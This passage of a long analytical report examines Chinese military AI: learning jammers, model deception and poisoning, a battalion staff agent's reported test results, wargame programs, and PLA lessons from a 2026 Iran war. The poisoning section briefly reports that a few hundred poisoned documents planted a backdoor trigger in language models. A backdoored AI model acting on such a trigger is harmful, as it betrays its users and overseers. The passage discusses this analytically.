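5. The jammer assesses whether its response worked and stores the result.

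A 2025 review by Liu Jiaqi, in a Chinese missile journal, divides the jammer's work into similar parts: reconnaissance, jamming, assessment and a knowledge base that keeps changing. Wu Zhijian wrote in *PLA Daily* in November 2026 that older radars resist jamming with preset parameters, while a radar with deep learning keeps collecting echoes, clutter and jamming signals during combat and uses them to train and adjust itself.

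The assessment in step 5 is difficult because the jammer has no access to the radar's display. It has to infer the effect of its jamming from the radar's transmissions, for example from whether the radar stops tracking and goes back to searching. The ship could fake that change while another sensor follows the aircraft, and the jammer would then store a failed technique as a success.

### What "faster" means here

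Different parts of the exchange run at very different speeds. In April 2026 a team led by Li Fukai, an engineer at a leading Chinese defence electronics institute, published a paper on combining AI with the physics of radio waves, which Chen reported for the South China Morning Post in *‘New form of war’*. According to VietTimes' *Hình thức chiến tranh mới*, the team wrote that learning systems can redirect a radio beam within microseconds and that AI can predict the best frequency for long-range communication hours ahead. In *PLA Daily* in November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng put the time needed to sort electromagnetic and network data at seconds or even milliseconds.

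A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light. By then, a radio that changes channel 500 times a second has moved 100 times. Nobody can approve each response at that speed, so people have to decide beforehand which bands the system may jam, how much power it may use and when it must stay silent.

Faster processing helps a jammer only up to a point. The radio just described spends 2 milliseconds on each channel. A jammer that needs half a millisecond to find it and respond can disrupt three-quarters of that time, and one that needs a quarter of a millisecond can disrupt seven-eighths. But suppose the radio changes channels every tenth of a millisecond, and the route through the jammer to the receiver is 30 kilometres longer than the direct one. Radio waves need a tenth of a millisecond to cover the extra distance, so the jamming always arrives after the radio has changed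 channels, even if the jammer's computer takes no time.

These speeds do not carry over to a campaign. At 500 changes a second, the radio can make 30,000 trials a minute, and a bad choice loses a fragment of a message. A fleet that sails 500 nautical miles at 20 knots takes 25 hours to try one choice, so it has far fewer chances to learn, and it can't get back the ships it loses.

A July 2026 article on People's Daily Online claimed that the increasingly intelligent contest in the electromagnetic spectrum may change or even decide the outcome of joint operations. It could do so indirectly, because if jamming cuts the link to a missile in flight, the missile may miss a moving ship, and enough misses could lose a battle. But an algorithm that protects the link improves the engagement but not the commander's decision about where to send the fleet next.

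### When the opponent learns too

A jammer that reaches each channel too late has to predict the next one. As in the patrol problem, a good algorithm gains nothing against an opponent who randomises correctly. If the radio chooses at random among 100 channels, the jammer guesses right 1 percent of the time. A learning algorithm may find a pattern in the radio's choices if there is one.

Adapting to jamming can make a radio predictable. For example, a radio with two channels might always switch channels when jammed. A jammer that has learned this rule can switch at the same moment and block every message. A radio that picks a channel at random for each message would get about half of them through. Faster processing wouldn't help the first radio, because its rule would still be predictable.

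Chinese researchers are applying deep Q-networks and their variants to both jamming and anti-jamming. A deep Q-network is a program that tries actions, receives a score for each, and learns which action scores highest in which situation. *Multi-Mode Anti-Jamming for UAV Communications* uses such networks to help a drone's radio choose between switching to another channel, reflecting the jammer's own signal to carry a message, and collecting energy from the jamming. In simulation, the method learned 64 percent faster than conventional deep reinforcement learning and kept the chance of losing the link below 20 percent. *彩虹深度Q网络联合二分法的有源-无源干扰策略优化方法* (杨, 王 and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant to improve jamming strategies that combine active jamming, which transmits signals, with passive jamming, such as clouds of metal strips that reflect radar.

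The drone result shows how well the radio performs against the jammers in that simulation. If a learning radio met a learning jammer, each would be adapting to behaviour that the other was changing, so what either had learned a minute earlier might no longer hold. Zhang and Meng make a similar point about battle in general. They write that the best solution in a changing contest may change at any moment, so a commander should accept a satisfactory option that adapts well.

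Algorithmic superiority in the spectrum may therefore last only until the opponent notices and changes its methods. In January 2026, Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of the PLA's National Defense University expected such a spiral of "spear and shield" between unmanned weapons and the systems that counter them. They also expected confrontation between algorithms to matter more. Algorithms could become more important while each side's lead lasts for less time.

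### Hopping, decoys and spare links

The January article lists ways to resist an enemy's intelligent electronic warfare: dynamic frequency hopping, quantum encryption, AI-generated decoys, redundant communication links and mobile monitoring stations.

Frequency hopping works only while the two friendly radios know the sequence and the enemy doesn't. Ordinary encryption can protect that sequence as well as the message. Quantum encryption usually means sharing keys in a way that reveals an eavesdropper, but a jammer can drown out a message without reading it, so quantum encryption probably adds little protection against jamming.

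Spare links help most when they fail for different reasons. If jamming independently blocks each of three links half the time, at least one works 87.5 percent of the time. If one jammer blocks all three at once, the spares add nothing. A sensible design would therefore mix radio bands and use cables where possible.

The decoys in the article are realistic false targets meant to mislead enemy radar, communications and guidance systems at the same time, so that the enemy wastes weapons on them. If 4 missile launchers stand among 12 decoys that the enemy can't tell from launchers, and the enemy fires 8 accurate missiles at 8 of the 16 targets, it hits 2 launchers on average. Without the decoys, it could hit all 4.

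Designers can also hide a real signal among false ones. According to VietTimes, Li Fukai's team describes interleaving pulses so that a jammer cannot tell the two apart. In a test at the National University of Defense Technology, the error rate under strong jamming fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If those rates are per bit, a 1,000-bit message would arrive intact about 90 percent of the time, up from almost never. However, a jammer that had time to study the new signal might do better than the one in the test.

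### Corrupting what the algorithm sees

Decoys can fool people as well as machines, but machine learning has its own weaknesses, including vulnerability to poisoned data, which Sheng Fei and colleagues warned about. An enemy that can exploit these weaknesses does not need the better algorithm.

A deceptive input fools a model that has already been trained. In an example from IBM, researchers put a few small stickers on a stop sign, and an image model of the kind used in self-driving cars read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Most people would have overlooked the stickers. Guan Xiaohong of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave China Youth Daily a similar example, specially made glasses that cause a face-recognition system to mistake one man for another.

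Data poisoning happens during training. If an attacker mixes pictures of pears into a set labelled "apples", the model learns the wrong boundary between the two fruits. China Youth Daily reports that corrupting 2 to 3 percent of a large model's data may be enough to make it confuse wolves with sheep, though the newspaper does not name the research.

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears. British researchers and the AI company Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in language models regardless of size, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. The models produced gibberish whenever the trigger word appeared. 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* reported that China's Ministry of State Security warned about such hidden triggers in April 2026 and said data poisoning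 might involve espionage.

A radar or jammer learns from recorded signals, not web pages, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to it. But an enemy can influence those recordings without breaking into a PLA computer, because the PLA has to collect foreign signals to recognise them. A navy could transmit misleading patterns in every peacetime exercise and use different ones in war. The recordings would be accurate, but a model trained on them would look for the wrong signals.

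Wu's radar, which trains while it fights, is vulnerable to a quicker version of this trick. The enemy could jam it one way until it adapted, then switch to another kind of jamming just before an attack. The radar might adapt again within seconds, but a missile could get closer to its target in that time.

Engineers can train models to resist deception. *MFA-Net* (张, 朱 and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to help an anti-ship missile recognise its target despite decoys and interference. The system combines radar, infrared and intercepted radio signals, and learns how far to rely on each. During training, an algorithm searches for the small changes to the data that most disrupt the model's recognition, and the model learns to give the right answer despite them. The system scored 0.8531 on an index that combines accuracy, resistance to interference and speed, and it beat the comparison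 models. The index does not measure how often a missile hits its target, and this kind of training best prepares a model for changes similar to those used in training.

A decoy is less likely to work against three kinds of sensor, because it has to fool all of them. But Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, warns that militaries make their decision software more vulnerable when they mix secret intelligence with commercial and public data. Her example, in the text that Homeland Security News Wire reprinted, is a Chinese merchant ship that US forces nearly boarded after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. She uses the case to show the danger of combining unlike sources, but an enemy might cause the same kind of mistake deliberately by planting false data.

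### Taiwan's proposed reply

Chang Chih-wei's article on PLA wargaming, published in a Taiwanese navy journal in June 2026, recommends using deception against the PLA's decision aids. Chang fears that this software can estimate where Taiwanese ships are hiding from incomplete data and their past behaviour, even when the ships stop transmitting. He wants new electronic warfare systems to produce false heat, sound and radio signatures that are consistent with each other, or to feed the software contradictory data. He also wants camouflage that changes with the surroundings to confuse image recognition.

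A hypothetical example shows how a decoy could mislead software that locates ships. Based on past exercises, the software estimates a 70 percent chance that a ship is in harbour A and a 30 percent chance that it is in harbour B. It assumes that a certain radio signature is eight times as likely to appear at B when the ship is there as when it is not. A decoy that produces this signature at B raises the estimate for B to 77 percent, although the ship is still at A. Faster processing would not correct the error.

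The PLA could respond by trusting such signatures less. If the software treats the signature as only twice as likely when the ship is there as when it is not, the same decoy raises the probability of B to just 46 percent. But a genuine signature from a ship at B would also raise it to only 46 percent. Deception can therefore protect real ships even when the PLA suspects it, because it makes true data less useful.

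Chang's proposal is an adversary's view. He is a retired army colonel who wants Taiwan's navy to invest in these systems, and he reports no test of them against PLA software. He also expects false data to cause "overfitting", in which a model learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. A decoy in battle could exploit overfitting, but it would cause overfitting only if the PLA trained the software on the decoy's signals.

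Chang recommends frequency hopping, low-orbit satellites and several backup links for Taiwan's communications, much as the January article does for China's. If both sides adopt these measures, each will have to spend more time checking its sensor data. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a target can stop a force from firing at a decoy, but a real ship may have moved by then.

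## The battalion staff agent tested by the National University of Defense Technology

A headquarters can't double-check every report, so it needs to know which facts matter most. In March 2026 researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) described a program that picks out those facts for the commander of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Huang Bo led the team, and their paper appeared on 12 March in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The South China Morning Post covered it in English that spring in *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. Outlets in several countries then repeated the results of a 43 percent faster decision cycle and more than 90 percent accuracy under jamming.

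PLA Daily gave no source for its 2021 figures on past wars, but the NUDT figures at least come from an experiment.

### Finding what the commander doesn't know

Armies use the term "commander's critical information requirements" for the few questions whose answers would change a commander's decision. Before crossing a river, for example, a commander needs to know whether the bridge can carry tanks, but can usually ignore how many trucks are parked behind it. Chen Yen-ming (2026), a Taiwanese navy officer writing about American practice, argues that commanders can absorb only so much information, however fast it arrives, and that keeping such a list up to date reduces their mental load. A staff normally drafts the list and revises it as the fight develops, work that the NUDT agent does continuously.

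The agent combines a large language model with what La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* calls dynamic maps of the battlefield. These are probably knowledge graphs, since the Chinese term, *zhishi tupu*, can also mean "knowledge map". A knowledge graph stores facts as things and the links between them. One link might record that a tank company belongs to a certain battalion, and another that the company is on the coast road. In 2022 Deng Bangpeng and colleagues, also at NUDT, proposed in the same journal that software could generate a commander's information requirements from such a graph.

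From the press accounts and this earlier work, the process probably runs like this:

1. The language model reads incoming reports and turns them into entries in the graph. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-KE*, another NUDT paper, describe a method for extracting military facts in this way.
2. The agent compares the graph with what military doctrine would lead an officer to expect.
3. It ranks the gaps and dangers by their importance to the mission.
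4. It shows the commander the most urgent questions and suggests how to answer them.

Combining a language model with a graph is sensible because the model handles free text well, such as a hurried radio message, and the graph keeps an explicit record of what the headquarters knows. The software can easily detect when an entry in the graph, such as a unit's position, is empty.

### The missing reserves

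The team tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing, the kind of operation China would need to invade Taiwan. As troops and armour pushed inland from the beach, the agent detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move. Doctrine suggested that the enemy would also have reserves, but no report gave their location. The agent flagged this as a possible ambush and, within seconds, put forward reconnaissance units to look for them. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reports that a staff would usually need minutes of heated debate to do the same.

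Digi24 reports that the agent recommended sending the reconnaissance units, while La República reports that it assigned them. Digi24's version is more likely, because CW Pakistan describes a decision-support system. It also fits the position War on the Rocks finds throughout PLA Daily, that machines may draft options but the commander keeps final authority. If so, the agent was doing a staff officer's job, much as Li Minghai predicted for his "digital staff" in 2019.

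This is useful, because tired officers tend to concentrate on what is on the map and can overlook a missing unit. But the case is fairly easy, since officers learn early in training to ask where the enemy's reserve is. A gap that no manual describes would be a harder test of whether a machine can orient.

An enemy who knew how the agent worked could also exploit it. If he had already committed all his tanks, the agent would search for a reserve that no longer existed. He could also park a few dummy tanks where a reserve ought to be, so that the agent would have an entry for the reserve in its graph and stop searching.

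### What the 43 percent measures

A 43 percent improvement can mean that the time fell by 43 percent or that the speed rose by 43 percent. For a decision cycle that originally took 30 minutes, the difference is considerable:

| | Length of one cycle | Cycles in five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Speed rises by 43 percent | 21 minutes | about 14 |
| Time falls by 43 percent | 17 minutes | about 17.5 |

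If the time fell by 43 percent, the cycle became about 1.75 times as fast, but if the speed rose by 43 percent, the time fell by only 30 percent.

CW Pakistan and Digi24 write "43 percent faster", which literally means a rise in speed and would cut the time by about 30 percent. La República writes that the agent cut response time almost in half and improved the cycle by 43 percent. "Almost half" could describe a 43 percent drop in time, but not a 30 percent one. Researchers usually time a task with and without a tool, and a journalist can easily turn "43 percent less time" into "43 percent faster". So the time probably fell by 43 percent, unless La República's "almost half" refers to a separate measurement.

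The accounts also differ on what the agent was faster than. CW Pakistan's version says it let the command team act faster than before, which compares a team that has the tool with one that doesn't. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says it made decisions faster than experienced commanders. That compares a machine with people, and could leave out the time a commander needs to read and approve the machine's advice. CW Pakistan's version fits a full decision cycle better, since an agent that only recommends reconnaissance can't complete the cycle alone.

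Either way, the gain may cover only work inside the headquarters, and the units would still need as long as before to move.

### More than 90 percent of what?

CW Pakistan describes the other result as memory, saying the agent recalled vital data with over 90 percent accuracy despite the jamming. The Defense Post describes it as accuracy in identifying relevant information. Both descriptions may come from "recall", a standard measure for search software, which is the share of relevant items that the software finds.

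If 20 facts matter to the commander and the agent lists 19 of them, its recall is 95 percent. But if those 19 are scattered through a list of 190, the commander has to read ten items for each one that matters. The agent's precision, the share of listed items that are relevant, is then only 10 percent. A staff aid needs both high precision and high recall. It also matters which fact is missing, since it could be the one about the enemy's reserve.

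If the figure measures memory, it is less impressive, because jamming stops new messages from arriving but doesn't erase what a computer has already stored. Knowing when a stored fact has gone out of date is harder. An enemy company that was on the coast road at noon could be 10 kilometres away by half past twelve.

### Five officers and one beach

The agent competed against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. CW Pakistan adds that they had experience in amphibious warfare research, but they may not have been battalion commanders.

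Five officers is a small sample for a figure as exact as 43 percent. Suppose the average saving across the five was 43 percent, and individual officers' savings typically differed from that by about 20 percentage points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for officers in general would then run from about 18 to 68 percent. That would still suggest a real improvement, but it could be modest or very large. Repeating the same landing with the same officers would not show how the agent performs elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested it in cities or mountains, according to Digi24.

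The team that built the agent also tested it. The 90 percent figure depends on a judgment about which information was critical. If the developers based that judgment on the doctrine they had put into the agent, a high score would partly show that the agent followed that doctrine. A more convincing test would have outside officers write the answers and include an opponent who sends false reports as well as jamming true ones.

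Digi24 also reports a "cold start" problem. The agent has no baseline for a commander who is new or has no record of past decisions. It presumably uses earlier decisions to predict what a particular commander will want to know. The lack of a baseline is a problem in war, when a captain may have to take over a battalion because its commander is dead. Relying on past decisions also means that the agent could learn a commander's bad habits. If he never asked about his left flank in exercises, the agent might rank information about it low.

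The American think tank FPRI (2025) also sees such systems as the PLA's substitute for combat experience, but the records this agent would learn from come only from exercises. La República reports that the developers also expect difficulties in situations without precedent, and a landing on Taiwan would probably produce many of these.

The researchers plan to get several agents to work together, adapt the system for smaller units, and make it more resilient with technology similar to blockchain. Blockchain keeps matching copies of a record on many computers, so the data could survive the destruction of one headquarters. But the computers would still have to exchange updates, which is difficult under jamming.

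### Whether battalions already use it

The South China Morning Post used "deploys" in its headline but "reportedly deployed" in its opening lines. The Defense Post describes the agent as something China is testing. CW Pakistan gives the most precise account, reporting that the team has built the agent into a command information platform "capable of supporting battalion-level operations". That description does not establish that any battalion has received the software.

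CW Pakistan also reports that the developers suggest the agent may be the world's first autonomous command tool integrated into frontline operations, but none of these news accounts names a unit that uses it. The evidence supports the existence of a working prototype inside PLA command software, but not routine use in battalions.

Another reason for caution is that a news story can differ greatly from the paper it is based on. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post based a story about military AI and commercial language models on a paper in the same journal. Shares in Baidu, the Chinese technology company named in the story, fell by 11.5 percent the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* called the story a complete misrepresentation of a badly written paper, and argued that the paper contained no military AI and no experiment on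 Baidu's model. The reports about Huang's team describe an actual test in some detail, so the 2024 case doesn't discredit them.

Outside researchers can't easily settle the question. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because reliable information is lacking. It describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect. But the procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied make trials in units at least plausible.

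### The engineers called "digital staff officers"

On 19 July 2026 Chinese news sites carried a PLA Daily report with a headline about an upgrade to the algorithms of a "digital staff officer" (*shuzhi canmou*). In the article, also carried by the website of China's national radio (CNR, 2026), the phrase is soldiers' nickname for a team of software engineers, although the headline seems to describe a machine. The engineers, whose average age is under 30, build and repair systems for an unnamed unit.

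Some of the problems the engineers met were basic. In an exercise the previous year, the volume of drone images and radar signals overwhelmed the unit's situational awareness system. Staff had to export images, convert them to another format and enter them again, and by the time they had a clear view of the enemy, the opportunity had passed. The delay came from handling the data, not from the commander's thinking, and a language model would not have removed it. The engineers rebuilt the route from data collection to display.

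Another model calculated quickly but badly misjudged the area its fire would cover. It also misunderstood ordinary military terms such as "coordination" and "suppression". The engineers improved it with training records and data from the field. Language models in general may need this sort of help. Cui Xiaolong and colleagues at the People's Armed Police Engineering University listed the understanding of military language in specific tasks among the main advantages of their Aiwu system.

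A supply-planning system also produced unrealistic results, so its developers went out with a support unit to learn the work. According to the article, after such repairs one system in an exercise could send data directly to firing units tens of kilometres away. In another exercise, target recognition went wrong and technicians had to come and correct the algorithm.

The article is promotional, and every failure it describes is eventually resolved. But PLA Daily had little reason to invent the failures, so they are better evidence than the successes. They suggest that at least one unit was using this kind of software in exercises by 2026 and needed engineers nearby to keep it working. A battalion using Huang's agent in a real landing would probably need engineers nearby too.

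### Programs that command in wargames

NUDT also developed Zhanlu ("Battle Skull"), a program that gives the orders itself. According to Chang Chih-wei's article on PLA wargaming, the developers train Zhanlu on games between people and games it plays against itself. At China's national wargaming contest in 2020, Zhanlu-2 defended a fleet against a mass air attack. Without human orders, it coordinated the ships' air defences with the remaining aircraft and used decoys to make the attackers waste ammunition.

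Xianzhi ("Prophet"), a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat a team of experienced staff officers by a wide margin in 2017. Chang's fear that software could locate Taiwan's hidden ships is mainly about this program. In the landing scenario, Huang's agent produced a question about where the reserves were and a proposal to send scouts. A program like Xianzhi would estimate their position from the enemy's past behaviour, which is faster than scouting but depends on the enemy behaving as before.

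Chang also writes that Zhanlu took part in Joint Sword-2024, a large PLA exercise around Taiwan, and in Chinese coast guard patrols near the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen. His source is an opinion column, which is weak evidence for military use. The contest results are firmer evidence, but a program that wins a simulated battle may have mastered only the simulation, including its errors. Defense One, noting how unpredictable real combat is, has similar doubts about a Chinese system from 2020 that adapts its strategy to different opponents.

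Nine years after Xianzhi's victory, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) described traditional wargame agents as poor at adapting, simplistic in strategy and expensive to build, and proposed combining them with large language models. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) reported good results from a planner that uses the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 and revises its tasks as the battle changes.

The National Defense University has gone furthest in giving an AI command, though only in a laboratory. Stephen Chen reported for the South China Morning Post that its scientists gave an AI commander supreme authority in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA. They modelled it on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws. According to Chen, China forbids AI to lead its actual forces.

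## The 2026 Iran war in PLA commentary

The Chinese programs that command in wargames have faced only simulated enemies. PLA authors got a real campaign to study on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. One of the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Americans called the campaign Operation Epic Fury, and it ran until late May, according to Shephard Media's *Artificial intelligence*. Earlier American wars in the Gulf had changed the PLA. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, writes that the 1991 war revealed how obsolete China's Soviet-derived weapons were, and that the Iraq War pushed the PLA towards its joint theatre commands.

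### PLA Daily's commentary of 23 April

On 23 April, in the eighth week of the campaign, PLA Daily published a commentary urging the PLA to adopt AI faster. Liu (2026) reported it in the South China Morning Post article *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, without naming the commentary's author. The commentary claims that this was the first time AI had been used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. It says AI-driven warfare is at a "turning point" and that a rapid shift to AI in combat is inevitable.

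It then lists uses that the PLA should develop:

- early warning software that tracks the enemy and predicts what he intends;
- command software that simulates battles, drafts several plans for comparison and responds to sudden threats within seconds;
- forecasts of repair and supply needs, and unmanned delivery to the front;
- weapons that find their targets despite jamming, and swarms that form up by themselves;
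- protection against hacking, jamming and disinformation.

The commentary also calls for "anti-AI" methods to disrupt an enemy's kill chain, and for keeping a human in the loop when crewed and unmanned weapons work together. Most of this is a list of capabilities to acquire. Only the four stages of the cycle describe what American forces did in Iran, so the mention of swarms is not evidence that any flew there.

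Others had already claimed a "first" for AI. Gity (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard*, claimed it for the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. In March 2026 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir, called the new campaign the first large combat operation that AI had really driven, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War* (2026). Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, one of the main programs involved, so Sankar had a commercial interest in the claim. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, reject the label and describe the campaign as the latest step in a long effort to shorten the kill chain.

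PLA Daily makes the narrower claim that AI took part at every stage. That may well be right, but AI could still have made little difference at some of them.

### What American sources say AI did

Neither government would explain in detail how it was using AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times summarised on 8 March. Officers and technical specialists described its use at all four of PLA Daily's stages and in managing ammunition and spare parts.

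The clearest benefit was in reading intelligence. Former officers told the Journal that human analysts usually read at most 4 percent of the collected material. This supports the part of Li Minghai's 2019 argument in which he blamed the fog of war on unread data.

Up to about 40 specialists may help plan one operation, and a change to one specialist's part affects the others' work. If a target moves farther away, for example, the planners may need a different aircraft, crew and fuel load. Software can work out these effects at once. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials credited Maven with identifying priority targets and helping to choose weapons for them.

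Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, gave the most precise figure for time saved. He told the Senate in May that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to convert top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a lower classification and get it to a crew. AI tools did this in two to three seconds, with people on the loop, according to Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026). That made this step at least 400 times as fast, though the crew still had to turn the aircraft away from the missile battery.

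Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) cites US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, for the figures that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Two days later the Journal put the total at more than 3,000, so the pace after the first day averaged only about 300 targets a day. Lee's *From Target Detection to Strike with Zero Delay* (2026) gives a total of more than 5,500 by 11 March for American and Israeli forces together.

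Much of the first day's speed probably came from a target list that planners had prepared in advance. The Journal credits months of planning and a large military build-up as well as AI. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says humans alone could not achieve the opening tempo. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If the comparison is fair, planners in 2003 managed more than half as much without today's AI.

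Defence Industry Europe reported that Cooper also said people always make the final decision to strike. One officer approving the first day's 1,000 targets in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers dividing the list would have had over 14 minutes per target, and commanders could have approved many fixed targets before the war. The number of strikes therefore doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the software's suggestions. Cooper's statement covers who made the decisions, which is easier to establish than how much they relied on the software.

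### Intelligence, aircraft and munitions

Jones and Kinsella report that a former Israeli intelligence agent claimed of the strikes on Khamenei, "Sixty seconds – that's all it took." Sky News Arabia reports that Israel's planners had been penetrating Iranian data and communications for years and used AI to analyse them.

Kuang Lasheng of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences drew the same lesson. He argues that spies, technical collection, rehearsals and records of people's daily movements gave the American software the data it needed. He thinks even a powerful algorithm has little value if its information is unreliable or out of date. His argument appears in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), a survey by the retired US Army officer Tye Graham.

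On 28 February, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran says that at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Klare cites a New York Times report that US investigators found the United States responsible. Howard's *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (2026) attributes the strike to outdated data. Outdated data can mislead a human planner too, so this doesn't establish that software picked the target.

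The United States and Israel also had a large advantage in the air. Military Times reported that Iranian fire had brought down two crewed American aircraft by mid-May, a small number for a campaign that had struck thousands of targets. But their control of the air was incomplete. Iran had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reaper drones, and Conley's team built its tool because aircraft were in danger.

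Striking each target on a list also requires a weapon. The Americans had ship-launched attack drones, F-22 fighters in Israel and B-2 bombers that flew from the United States. A force with the same software and a tenth of the bombs could have planned the first day's strikes just as quickly but carried out only about 100 of them.

### One side's speed

It is unclear whether Iran had anything comparable to Maven. The PLA commentators in Graham's survey credit Iran with cheap unmanned weapons that used up expensive interceptors, and do not describe a rival decision system. Iran may have had some help from foreign AI. Three days before the war, a Chinese start-up began publishing AI-labelled satellite images of American forces in the region. By 1 March it had catalogued about 2,500 items at bases in five countries, 聯合新聞網 reports. Anyone could use such a catalogue to choose fixed targets, but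 it would not draft plans or redirect forces during a battle.

The war is poor evidence for an "algorithm game" because Iran was not a comparable opponent. It shows how fast a rich and well-prepared attacker could work when its software was under limited pressure. The war would have been more informative if Iran had been able to jam American data links, feed Maven false signals and use its own software to move missile launchers before each strike. A campaign in which both sides had similar aircraft and one had clearly better algorithms would also have been more informative.

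The war is more useful as a test of the idea that a few fast strikes can paralyse an opponent. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) reports an estimated 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, including those that killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles the next day, and the campaign continued for almost three months. Iran's forces kept working, at least in the short run, after a faster enemy had killed the country's leader. Their coordination may still have been seriously damaged, since units can keep firing missiles under orders they received before the war.

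### Where PLA authors disagreed

PLA authors drew different lessons from the war. Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Sciences took a view close to that of the 23 April commentary. On 13 April he wrote in PLA Daily that the war accelerated a shift from "human-led linear killing" to networked kill webs that use AI. Authors at the National University of Defense Technology studied Maven and found uses for AI throughout a kill web, including combining intelligence, ranking targets and planning routes.

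Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, from the same institute as Xu, paid more attention to how a weaker side survives. They described "systems guerrilla warfare", in which the weaker side spreads out its command, keeps backup headquarters and wears down the enemy's defences with cheap weapons. If a defender has 100 interceptors and faces 150 drones, 50 will get through even if every interceptor destroys one. Software can choose to let through the 50 that will do the least harm, but it cannot raise the number stopped above 100.

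Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of the National Defense University wrote in Guangming Daily that attacks on targets behind the front, including ports, pipelines, power stations and data centres, can weaken a whole combat system. In May, a Chinese think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security made a similar point about commercial cloud computing.

An early list of PLA lessons had little to do with algorithms. The Cipher Brief quotes the first item as "Deadliest Threat: The Enemy Within", which specialists connect with Iranian betrayals and China's own fear of dissent. Other items warned against blind faith in peace and acknowledged superior American firepower.

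The Chinese government also used the American campaign as a warning. On 11 March, answering a question about American AI use in Iran and Venezuela and the Pentagon's quarrels with technology companies, the defence ministry cautioned against relying too heavily on AI in decisions to kill and called for human control. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call this criticism hypocritical because the PLA wants similar tools. The charge is somewhat harsh, since PLA authors also call for human supervision. Some of the PLA authors they reviewed warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors destroy trust in the system and weaken the commander's authority. Still, six weeks after the ministry's warning, PLA Daily presented the same campaign as proof of what AI could do.

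Later articles refer to recent conflicts without naming Iran. "Military Rules before Algorithms", published in PLA Daily on 1 October, argued that a technical advantage does not become fighting power by itself. According to the article, muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through new organisation, tactics and command. In the same newspaper on 25 November, Zhang Xicheng agreed with the April commentary that the PLA must hurry, because a late starter may never catch up. But he complained that some units use intelligent equipment with the habits of mechanized war. He wrote that even advanced machines are only "technological ornaments" if data don't flow between them.

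Graham concludes that the war largely reinforced what PLA researchers already believed, which is a reason to be careful with the lessons they drew from it. Advocates of AI, cheap drones and dispersed command all found support in the same campaign, and none had said beforehand what result would change their minds.

### Learning during the war

A PLA Daily article of 3 November 2026 by Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei departs furthest from the usual case for speed. They write that weapons and combat systems are approaching physical limits of speed, so further gains bring sharply diminishing returns. They expect the advantage in intelligentized war to come from how fast a force improves while it is fighting. Their evidence comes from "recent local wars", in which each side repeatedly countered the other's drones and then had to upgrade its own.

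They describe three ways to improve. A single aircraft or vehicle can learn from its own fights, even when its communications are poor. The force can feed real combat data into a digital copy of the battlefield and test new software there before installing it. Units can also share lessons over a network, so that an aircraft in one area can pass what it learns to others within minutes.

The authors think this works much better in war than in peace, because an enemy reveals its real equipment and hidden tactics only when it fights. This partly addresses the PLA's shortage of combat data, though the PLA would still enter the first battle without that data.

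If two air forces start out equal and each software update makes a force 5 percent more effective, one that updates every week will improve by 48 percent in eight weeks, and one that updates every four weeks will improve by 10 percent. The first will then be about a third more effective than the second. In a three-day war, neither would have updated. The authors therefore expect the gap to widen in a long war, and think a quick victory is very difficult between opponents of similar strength. Their view differs sharply from that of Li Minghai, who describes a battle that the side with the better algorithm has won before it starts.

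A wrong lesson would spread through the network as quickly as a right one. Yuan and colleagues also want to slow the enemy's learning by finding out when its weapons receive new software and over which links.

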